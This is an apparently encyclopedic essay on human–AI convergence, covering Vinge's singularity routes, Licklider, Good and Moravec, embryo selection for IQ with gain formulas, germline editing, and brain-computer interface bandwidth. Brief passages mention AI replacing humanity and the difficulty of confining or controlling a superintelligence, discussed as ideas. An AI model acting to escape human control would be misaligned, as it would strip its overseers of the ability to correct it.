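# The Convergence of Human and Artificial Intelligence and the Idea of a Last Unaugmented Generation

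## What a convergence scenario claims

A convergence scenario describes a future in which human and artificial intelligence become closely joined or hard to tell apart. In some versions, people gain new mental powers through genetics or brain implants. In others, they work so closely with software that nobody can say where the person's thinking stops, or their minds run on computers instead of brains. Computer scientists, philosophers, novelists and company founders have discussed the idea for more than sixty years without quite settling on a shared vocabulary.

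Here, augmentation, or enhancement, means a technical change that raises a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been. An unaugmented person has had no such change, though writers disagree about whether using a phone or a chatbot counts as one. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Uploading means moving a person's mental processes from the brain to a computer, all at once or piece by piece. "The merge", a term OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used in a 2017 essay, is the joining of humans and AI into one system or one population.

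Some writers add that people alive today belong to a "last unaugmented generation", the last to live and think without such changes. The phrase has no settled definition. The blogger richaronow1, in *We Are the Last Humans to Think Alone*, is concerned with everyday conversation with AI, while raisini, in *The Last Human Generation*, means altering human biology.

### Vinge's four routes

Much of the later discussion goes back to *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working.

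His argument for a sudden break runs through a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works on them. Humans can run through "what if" cases in their heads, and so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a similar gap between themselves and present-day humans. They could also create minds more intelligent than themselves, on a shorter schedule each time. Nothing in this depends on what the first superhuman mind is made of, and Vinge listed four ways to get one:

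- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between computers and people so intimate that the user may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological methods of improving the human intellect.

Of these routes, only computers that wake up by themselves are AI in the usual sense. Every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware, and he based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He also described how the forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, a minority of the participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. Progress would then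 level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

### The case for intelligence amplification

Vinge used the term intelligence amplification (IA) for the network and interface routes, which aim to reach superhuman ability by improving humans and their tools rather than by building AI. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) also included biological research. The category is very wide because it counts every improvement in people's access to information, or in their ability to pass it on, as some increase over natural intelligence. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. On this reading, amplification was well under way in 1993, mostly through the work of engineers who did not think of it as intelligence amplification.

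Vinge judged intelligence amplification (IA) "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI. An AI builder has to work out what a mind is and then build all of it, while someone who amplifies a human only has to add to a working mind, in which evolution has already solved the hardest development problems. As precedents from biology, he cited A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an attachment to a more primitive, crystal-based form, and Lynn Margulis's case that cooperation between organisms drives evolution. He called these analogies conjectural. They suggest that something new can grow out of something old, but they don't show how quickly it would do so compared with a machine that engineers build from nothing.

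The argument is strong for the projects he proposed that require no theory of the brain. He wanted tournaments to admit teams of a human and a chess program, groups of people to work over local networks as a kind of combined organism, and designers to treat the Internet as a joint human and machine tool. The argument is weaker for his proposed direct brain links. A slow link of 100 bits per second might work without precise targeting, because the brain would learn to use it, and even that speed would help stroke victims. A link to the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but engineers would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast channel to the existing senses would be harder still.

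Amplifying human intelligence, supposedly the easier route, gets harder once it involves improving the brain from inside. The builder then has to understand a good deal of how the brain works, which amplification was meant to avoid. Vinge saw this difficulty and suggested growing the interface together with an embryo's brain, so that the connections would form during normal development. He proposed starting with animals and expected no success in the first years.

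Even if amplifying human intelligence is the easier path, it may not lead as far. Vinge (2010) observed that the human side of any network stops at a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. In his 1993 essay, he had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but by the end he was not sure that it was.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Vinge was drawing together two older lines of thought, one about partnership with computers and one about machines that would leave people behind.

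The classic statement of the partnership view is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960). He hoped that within a few years human brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly", and compared them to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, two unlike organisms that cannot live without each other. Computers of the time worked through problems that someone had fully specified in advance, and he wanted machines that could help while a person was still working out what the problem was. To show the need, he cited a record of his own working hours from 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that he was the only subject.

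In the partnership that Licklider described, people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines do the routine work in between. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he presented symbiosis as the stage before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be able to do much militarily significant thinking around 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

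Five years later, the statistician I. J. Good described a scenario without the human partner. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good (1965) also wrote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that human survival depended on building one early. Vinge adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but rejected the idea that the machine would be a tool, arguing that humans are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

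Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that people who wanted a part in the future would have to move their minds into machines. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) estimated the computing power of the brain from that of the retina. Matching the retina takes about a billion computer instructions per second; he multiplied by 10,000 for the whole brain and got ten trillion. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected supercomputers to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty. He thought biology could not keep up, since neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, and a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Moravec saw the human brain as the main handicap, whereas Vinge was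 optimistic about amplification because he thought the brain was a good place to start.

### Three outcomes under one name

By the time the idea reached a wide public, the word "singularity" covered all of this. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, reviewed the literature and found that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration and a sharp break in history. They split into two scenarios, one in which artificial superintelligence appears and one in which humans become superintelligent by merging with technology. The first is usually presented as a warning and the second as a promise, and Eden blamed much of the confusion in the debate on people who mixed them up. People still talk about the singularity without separating the two. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes Elon Musk saying in February 2025 that humanity was on the "event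 horizon of the singularity", and Altman saying four months later that it was already past it. As quoted, both remarks fit a future of enhanced humans as well as one without humans.

Eden's distinction concerns where superintelligence comes from. What happens to people is a separate question, with three distinct possible outcomes. Humans and AI may become one population, AI may replace humans, or several kinds of mind may live side by side.

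The philosopher David Chalmers drew up a similar list in *The Singularity* (2010), giving humans four options in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction corresponds to replacement. Isolation and inferiority are both ways of living side by side, the first with little contact and the second with lower standing for humans. Integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, corresponds to the single population. Chalmers preferred integration because isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere, and inferiority might be unworkable beside machines that run enormously faster than people.

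But Chalmers also thought that humans who wanted to match the speed of machines would probably have to give up their biological core entirely in the long run. Integration would then be very similar to replacement. In either case the world would contain no biological humans, and an outside observer might see no difference. The two outcomes differ in whether some of the machines are people who have changed, and examining the hardware would not settle that question.

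Moravec's work shows how easily a writer can shift from one outcome to another. *Mind Children* forecasts replacement, a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and culture passes from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. Moravec then calls being upstaged a disappointing prospect and offers readers a way to join the machines. A few pages later, the transferred minds share memories so freely that individuals become temporary combinations of other people's experiences, which amounts to a single, thoroughly merged population.

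Coexistence gets less attention, though Vinge came to take it seriously. In 1993 he preferred to compare the arrival of superintelligence to the rise of humans among the animals, in which one newcomer became dominant. In 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion might be a closer comparison, when many complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago. If most of the routes to superintelligence succeed, many kinds of mind could exist at once, unless the earliest block the rest. He gave ordinary humans a place among them as an "all-purpose backup", since disaster can strike any kind of being. Even the happiest version in his 1993 essay, where humans become their own successors, includes some people who stay as they were.

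### The five parts of a scenario

Any convergence scenario needs five parts. One is a route, a technique that raises human abilities. Without it, the scenario becomes Good's, in which machines improve and people do not.

It also needs a claim about how fast that route will progress compared with AI. Chalmers pointed out that enhancement might produce the first superhuman intelligence, or might arrive later, perhaps as something AI systems do for people. The order matters a great deal because minds that begin as enhanced or emulated humans would probably keep basic human values, with the familiar faults, whereas designers would have to put values into a non-human system. He saw no guarantee that the human-based methods would come first.

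A convergence scenario also has to explain who gets the enhancement technique, how fast it spreads and whether anyone can refuse it, because one enhanced volunteer in a laboratory changes very little about the species. Vinge argued that competition would drive adoption, since the economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance is so large that a ban merely ensures someone else gets it first. His argument is a reason to expect that some people will adopt the technique, but it falls well short of showing that everyone will.

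Convergence scenarios often include an unargued claim about power. Vinge paraphrased the novelist David Brin as imagining a computer layer that supplies processing power while the organic brain continues to supply desires and goals. This attractive picture assumes that whoever has the desires will also be in charge. Licklider was more careful, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

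The last part of a convergence scenario is a claim about who survives. Chalmers asked separately whether an uploaded version of a person would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. A similar question arises about whether humanity as a whole would survive if its successors shared little with it.

The table sets out how three of the early accounts fill in these parts.

| Part | Licklider | Moravec | Vinge |
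|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Close work with interactive computers | Moving the mind from brain to machine | Networks, interfaces and biology, alongside AI |
| Rate compared with AI | Partnership leads for an interim, then machines do | Machines overtake; biology cannot catch up | Amplification is probably the easier road |
| Uptake | Shared computers that many users reach over networks | Individuals choose it so as not to be left behind | Competition makes it hard to stop |
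| Power | People set the goals, at least early on | Machines come to run and improve themselves | Humans may succeed themselves; no reliable way to confine a superintelligence |
| Who survives | People, unchanged in body | The transferred person, until minds blend | Enhanced humans and some unaltered ones, at best |

The five parts are separate claims, so a reader can accept four and reject the fifth. Each part can be plausible while the whole scenario is unlikely, because their probabilities multiply. For illustration, if each part has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole scenario has a chance of about 33 percent.

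Vinge, by contrast, argued that the number of research lines that could lead to superhuman intelligence was one of the strongest reasons to expect it, because if one fails, another may succeed. This argument supports the arrival of superintelligence by some route, including AI with no human in it. It gives much less support to the merge, which needs one of the human routes to succeed before events settle the remaining parts of the scenario without it.

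## Raising human intelligence by biology

A limited form of Vinge's biological route is already on sale. Several American companies score embryos for intelligence, and some parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) rely partly on those scores to choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. Biological augmentation here means any technique that acts on genes or brain tissue without connecting the brain to a computer. It includes selecting among embryos, repeated selection in laboratory-grown cells, editing the DNA that children inherit, and treating the adult brain. The effect of embryo selection is small compared with what repeated selection or editing might do if they worked.

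### How embryo selection works

Clinics have tested embryos since the early 1990s, at first mainly for diseases caused by a single gene. These tests are reliable because one mutation largely determines whether the disease develops. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which results from a specific mutation in the HBB gene. Intelligence depends instead on thousands of variants, most of which have a minute effect, and on upbringing, schooling and chance.

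A polygenic score adds up these small effects. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on mental tests, and estimate how much one copy of each variant raises or lowers the result on average. An embryo carries zero, one or two copies of each variant. The laboratory multiplies each count by the estimated effect and adds the products to get the embryo's score.

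To use the score, a clinic creates n embryos, a laboratory scores each one from a few cells, and the clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score. Nobody alters any DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance. Strictly speaking, selection augments nobody, because it changes which child is born without changing any of the possible children. Most writers still count it as enhancement because it raises the average ability of the children who are born.

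The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is:

gain in IQ points = E[max of n] × 15 × √(R²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely IQs spread around the average. R² is the share of the variance in IQ across the population that the score predicts. The division by two is there because embryos from the same two parents differ less than strangers do. If people pair off at random, siblings' scores have half the population's variance. E[max of n] is how far above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve falls on average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

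With ten embryos and an R² of 0.5, the square root is 0.5 and the expected gain is about 11.5 IQ points. With an R² of 0.05, the gain is about 3.6 points. The table gives the expected gain for other cases, including an R² of 0.19, which is close to what one company reported in 2026.

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.19 | R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
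| 100 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 18.8 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. At an R² of 0.19, the gain from choosing among a hundred embryos is only about 60 percent larger than from choosing among ten, and ten is already a high number. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) warns that many IVF cycles yield too few embryos for ranking to matter, and that some patients have only one. If the best-scoring embryo fails to implant, the parents move to a lower-scoring one and lose part of the gain.

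### Estimates from 2014 to 2026

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. They assumed that a couple's embryos would differ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5. No polygenic score of the time was nearly that accurate, so the estimate applies to a mature technology. Even then, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

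Two later estimates used the polygenic scores available at the time. In 2016, the essayist Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that selecting from ten embryos would give about 3 points. He put the ceiling at 9 points, because common variants seemed to explain about a third of the variance in test results. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) put the average gain at about 2.5 points. The formula gives 2.5 points for ten embryos at an R² of about 0.02, or for five embryos at about 0.04. The optimistic and pessimistic papers therefore disagree mainly about which level of accuracy is worth discussing, and much less about how selection works.

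Accuracy has since improved. In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, presented an intelligence model that uses about seven million variants. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest scorers among ten embryos. The benefit to the child is the smaller gap between the top embryo and an average one, which Nucleus puts at 7.2 points. The company tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British research database, and found that it explained about 19 percent of the variation in cognitive ability. An R² of 0.19 in the formula gives 7.1 points, so the projected gain follows from the reported accuracy.

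Other recent estimates are similar. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 overview of the industry, put the gain from a predictor sold by the company Herasight at 6 to 9 points, depending on the number of embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, estimates a gain of about 6 points at best from ten embryos. Sceptics and sellers now differ by only a few points, and the 2019 estimate of 2.5 looks too low for the best current predictors.

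An average gain is a poor predictor of any one child's result. Karavani and colleagues found that in large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. For IQ, suppose that siblings' results correlate at 0.5 and that a genetic score explains 19 percent of the variance. The embryo with the highest score out of ten would then grow up to have a higher IQ than an unselected sibling about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

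### Why scores work less well within a family

A score that predicts accurately across a population can be much less accurate among siblings. Its weights come mostly from comparisons between unrelated people, who differ in more than their DNA. Parents who carry variants linked to long schooling often also provide a home that favours schooling, so the estimated effect of the variants includes some of the effect of the home. Differences in living standards between ancestry groups distort the weights similarly, as does people's tendency to marry others like themselves. These influences don't help distinguish between two embryos of the same couple, because both would have the same ancestry and grow up with the same parents.

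Emily Merchant of UC Davis points out that the most recent polygenic score for educational attainment explains about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings. Since the gain from selection depends on the square root of the share of variance explained, that drop cuts the expected gain by about two-fifths. Among people of colour, the score explains almost none of the variance. Merchant also cites a 2021 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found no statistically significant difference in expected education between embryos selected for it and embryos picked at random.

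The companies have responded by testing scores on siblings. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* treats such validation as essential, and the 19 percent that Nucleus reports also comes from comparisons within families. Sibling tests answer the most serious technical objection to the older scores, at least for families of European ancestry. They don't show how well scores based on adults will work for children who grow up decades later, under different conditions.

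Part of the remaining disagreement is about the tests. A short mental test measures ability with considerable random error, which makes any predictor look worse than it is. Statisticians correct for this by dividing R² by the test's reliability, the share of variance in results that reflects real differences. If the reliability is 0.6, an R² of 0.12 against the test becomes 0.20 against the underlying ability, and the expected gain from ten embryos rises from 5.7 points to 7.3. The correction is reasonable for parents who care about ability rather than test results, but any error in the reliability estimate also makes the advertised gain wrong.

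### Effects on other traits

Many genetic variants influence several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Choosing the embryo with the highest intelligence score out of ten raises that score by an average of 1.54 sibling standard deviations. If a disease score has a correlation of 0.2 with the intelligence score, it rises by about 0.3 of a standard deviation as a side effect. If the correlation is −0.2, the disease score falls by the same amount, which benefits the child.

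Selecting an embryo for one trait can worsen or improve others, and it is disputed which happens more often. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine cautions that selection for one trait may inadvertently affect others. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight believes that harmful side effects are rare and helpful ones common. For example, the company says an embryo with a low risk of schizophrenia also tends to have a lower risk of severe depression. Herasight has a financial interest in this claim, though it is plausible for the diseases the company scores. Nobody can check for side effects on a trait that has no good score. The geneticist Susan Klugman raised that worry in NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), saying that parents might pick an embryo prone to a disease the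 test had missed.

Selecting for several traits at once also reduces the gain in each. Parents who give equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated trait get about 71 percent of the gain they would get from selecting for either one alone, so a gain of 7.1 IQ points falls to about 5.

### What parents can buy

By May 2026, NPR reported, the companies had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped produce dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies. Orchid Health screens only for disease risks. Herasight also screens for height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus even screens for left-handedness. Screening can cost up to $50,000, in addition to the cost of IVF.

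The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises against offering polygenic screening as a clinical service and places selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Its objections also cover screening for disease. For type 1 diabetes, selection might cut the relative risk by 35 percent, but the disease is so rare that the absolute risk would fall by only 0.12 percentage points. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, likewise found that a couple's embryos usually differed only modestly.

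In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) lists disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour among the predictions whose accuracy the company had overstated. The evidence did not show that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Selecting embryos by score could still raise IQ by several points on average, because a score can improve the odds even if it usually misses the best embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal, and it was still offering predictions of intelligence in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

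All these projected gains come from statistical models. The children are far too young for anyone to compare their adult IQs with the predictions.

### Repeated selection

A much larger gain would require many rounds of selection. *Iterated embryo selection* is a proposed way to fit several generations into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. Scientists would select the best embryos, derive stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Only the last round would produce a child. In theory, the method could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. It was the main exception to Shulman and Bostrom's forecast of modest effects.

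Selecting the best of ten embryos in each of five rounds, using a score with an R² of 0.19, would add about 35 IQ points if every round added as much as the first. Later rounds would probably add less, partly because selection reduces the genetic differences between embryos. Many variants in the score are also only markers, usually inherited with nearby DNA that affects intelligence. Chromosomes exchange pieces from one round to the next, which separates some markers from that DNA and makes the score less accurate.

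In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of the technology who writes as TsviBT (2025), argues that the bottleneck is the cell's epigenomic state, rather than the scores or making a cell with the desired genome. This state consists of the chemical marks and packaging that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire the right state as they develop in the body. A laboratory-grown cell may not, and so may be unable to produce a healthy baby even if its genome is excellent.

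TsviBT thinks that several ways around this are feasible within two decades, for much less than a Manhattan Project. One is to select whole chromosomes and assemble a good set, which would need fewer rounds. A cost estimate for an unsolved problem in cell biology deserves little weight, though he may be right that the science is closer than it looks. Even after a success, establishing safety would take a long time. As of 2026, no clinic offers repeated selection, and NPR describes laboratory-grown human eggs and sperm as part of a futurist vision.

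### Germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that will form one, so the child and any descendants inherit the change. It could introduce variants that neither parent carries, which selection can't do. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited at a single gene. Raising intelligence would require many more edits. A commenter in the online discussion *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* estimated that a few hundred edits to one cell would produce someone smarter than any human who has ever lived.

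The commenter's large condition was that scientists would need to know enough of the variants that cause the difference. Selection doesn't require this knowledge because an embryo inherits a marker along with the DNA around it, whereas editing only the marker achieves nothing. Each additional edit also adds to the risk of damage elsewhere in the genome. Scientists could make the edits over many rounds in cultured cells and check the results as they go, but they would then face the same epigenomic problem as in repeated selection.

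Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta that editing many sites in the genome at once may be quite a few years away. His company sells a competing method, but supporters of editing also say it needs more work.

### Changing the adult brain

The great advantage of gene therapy for adults is that it could help people who are already trained and working, but it is also much harder. The same commenter observed that an embryo starts as one cell, whereas a treatment for an adult would probably have to alter billions. It would have to reach those cells throughout the brain and make many correct edits in each. Some variants probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult would be too late.

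Even if the delivery problem were solved, gene therapy in adults could alter only the part of the genetic effect on intelligence that can still change after childhood. Nobody knows how large that part is. The studies behind polygenic scores can't be used to measure it, because they compare people who have carried their variants since conception.

### Enhancing humans before building AI

Some people who fear superintelligent AI want to reverse the expected order and raise human intelligence first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, call for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence and favour using the time to make people smarter. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar case in the 2024 survey *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*.

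He argues that people now alive can't work out how to build a general AI that leads to a good future, because that would probably require solving philosophical problems too hard for them to solve in the few decades available. Better brains would improve the relevant abilities, including creativity, judgement and wisdom. He therefore wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he says one person in a trillion reaches. He stops at seven because every further change to how humans develop adds risk.

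Seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points. Choosing once among ten embryos at current accuracy adds about 7 points, so the service now on sale provides roughly a fifteenth of that gain. The proposal therefore depends on repeated selection or extensive editing, and on using polygenic scores far outside the range in which anyone has tested them. Probably nobody among the world's eight billion people is at that level, so no study can show whether the small effects still add up there, or whether such a person would be wise as well as intelligent. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the uncertainty and says he made up the numbers used to compare methods in the summary table of the *Overview*.

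The usual objection to biological enhancement is that it would take too long. A comment on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, points out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, which is too late if general AI arrives within 15. The post's reply is that AI might take 40 or 50 years, and that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would then still reduce the risk. Earlier enhancement would help only if AI development is slow or governments slow it down.

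Yudkowsky and Soares put the halt first, which answers the objection in principle but makes their plan depend mainly on the halt. If reliable methods took ten years to develop, the first enhanced researchers would start work some 30 to 35 years from now, and the halt would have to last until they finished. Trial and error would also be slow. In *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, a list of projects for funders, Benson-Tilsen concedes that the genetic route helps only future children and is harder to improve by repeated attempts than engineering methods. He still prefers it because he thinks it is likely to work and would reduce disease in any case.

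Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, TsviBT (2025) expects amplifying human intelligence to lower the risk of extinction from AI, though he invites counterarguments. His expectation is most plausible if a halt to AI development holds, because additional talent could then go into safety without speeding up a race. Without a halt, AI developers would compete to hire the same unusually able people.

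## Connecting brains to computers

Genetic methods mostly benefit people not yet born, but a brain-computer interface (BCI) could in principle help adults. Vinge's interface route depends on a BCI. Augmentation here means a gain in mental ability from such a device. Phones and chatbots don't count, because they reach the brain through the eyes and ears.

Surgeons have implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in people who can't move or speak, with some remarkable results. Several company founders hope the same technology will eventually connect healthy people to AI. Their hope depends on the claim that people think much faster than they can type or talk.

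### From brain signal to output

A BCI can read the brain through electrodes on the scalp. These need no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal, and each electrode picks up the combined activity of a great many neurons. Surgeons can instead place electrodes inside the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where each one can detect the spikes, or brief electrical pulses, of a few individual neurons. The drawbacks are the surgery and a signal that can weaken over time, so the system needs frequent recalibration.

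Software then has to infer what the person is trying to do. In 2023, a Stanford team described a speech BCI used by a participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. As the participant tried to speak whole sentences, a neural network converted the spikes into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that make up words. A language model then searched a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most probable sentence. The language model supplies part of the accuracy because it favours common phrases, such as "a cup of tea" over "a cup of tree".

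The output can be text, a synthetic voice, or the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. The user sees or hears the result and corrects the next attempt.

Some devices also stimulate the brain with small electric currents. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a review of the field by the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang, cites a stimulation experiment in which artificial sensations of touch improved control of a robotic arm. Implants for blind people also use stimulation, turning camera images into electrical pulses.

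### Measuring the rate

Engineers compare BCIs by how much information they carry per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. For a device with which the user repeatedly picks one option from a set, the usual measure is a formula of the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw:

B = log2 N + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of options, P is the probability that the device registers the right one, and B is the number of bits per selection. The first term is the information a perfect selection would carry. The other two terms are negative and subtract the information lost to errors.

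With 26 letters and 95 percent accuracy, the terms are 4.70, −0.07 and −0.45, which add up to about 4.2 bits per selection. A user who selects a letter every two seconds sends 2.1 bits a second. If accuracy drops to 80 percent, each selection carries about 3.0 bits, and letters selected at random carry none.

Wolpaw's formula assumes that every option is equally likely, but English letters are not. After "q" the next letter is almost certainly "u", so it adds almost no information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) therefore count about one bit per character of English text. They cite a BCI that decodes attempted handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second by their count. Wolpaw's formula, with 26 letters and 95 percent accuracy, would give 6.3 bits a second for the same speed. BCI rates from different papers are comparable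 only if they were calculated the same way, because the choice of method alone can change the result fourfold.

### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink partly to prepare people for advanced AI. In remarks that Zheng and Meister quote, he said its long-term purpose was a fast link to the brain, so that people could be "symbiotic with AI". He added that communicating through our fingers is "just too slow".

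His argument assumes that a mind holds far more at any moment than hands or a voice can express. If so, a faster connection to computers would let people convey the rest. Without one, they could contribute little to a partnership with machines that exchange data millions of times faster, and little would be gained by having the machines wait for them.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher known for his predictions about the singularity, makes a similar complaint about phones. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), he thinks external devices slow people's access to the power of AI, and he wants to merge the smartphone with the brain.

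Kurzweil describes the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles most language and reasoning, as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Low levels pick out edges and sounds, and high levels deal with abstractions such as humour. He expects microscopic devices to connect the top levels to an artificial neocortex in remote data centres in the 2030s. The artificial part would add further levels to the hierarchy, much as the growth of the neocortex once gave human ancestors new abilities. Musk wants to speed up the exchange between a person and a machine, whereas Kurzweil wants the machine to do part of the person's thinking.

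### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister argue that the existing link between people and computers is already about as fast as it needs to be. They estimate that human behaviour carries roughly 10 bits of information a second, whatever the task. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is 10 bits a second at one bit per character. Narrating a presentation at a comfortable 160 words a minute gives about 13 bits a second.

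Those two figures could just reflect the speed of fingers and tongues, so the researchers also looked at tasks in which people mostly take information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed about 18 bits a second.

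The figure of ten bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rates behind it range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects during half a second, with reading at 28–45. One study of speech in 17 languages found 39 bits a second, three times the figure for narration, probably because its method allowed less for how predictable speech is.

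The senses take in information much faster than people can act on it. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but nearly all of that is lost before it affects what a person does. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of a much richer inner life "the Musk illusion". A person could do or think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and these feel available all at once, although the person can only do or think them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with his computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, a rate he could achieve with a telephone.

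If the estimate is right, even a perfect link would give a modest gain. If thought ran at 50 bits a second, the top of the estimated range, such a link would let a fast typist communicate five times faster, which is far short of the gap between people and machines. The cube and card results are the best evidence for this, because they largely take the hands out of the measurement. They don't rule out a faster inner stream of thought that never reaches behaviour. Jiang, who largely accepts the estimate, says the size of any such hidden stream is still an empirical question.

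### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit leaves out most of what a nervous system does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports their argument that the unconscious control of movement engages most neurons and carries most of a person's information. A rough calculation by Matt Angle, who works at the implant company Paradromics, supports them. Describing a body's posture by 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, ten times a second, already takes about 465 bits a second.

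The objection is a good reason to build faster links for people who want to control a robotic arm or walk in an exoskeleton. It supports Musk's argument much less, because that argument is about thoughts. Sauerbrei himself accepted the low rate for conscious tasks, according to The New York Times (2024).

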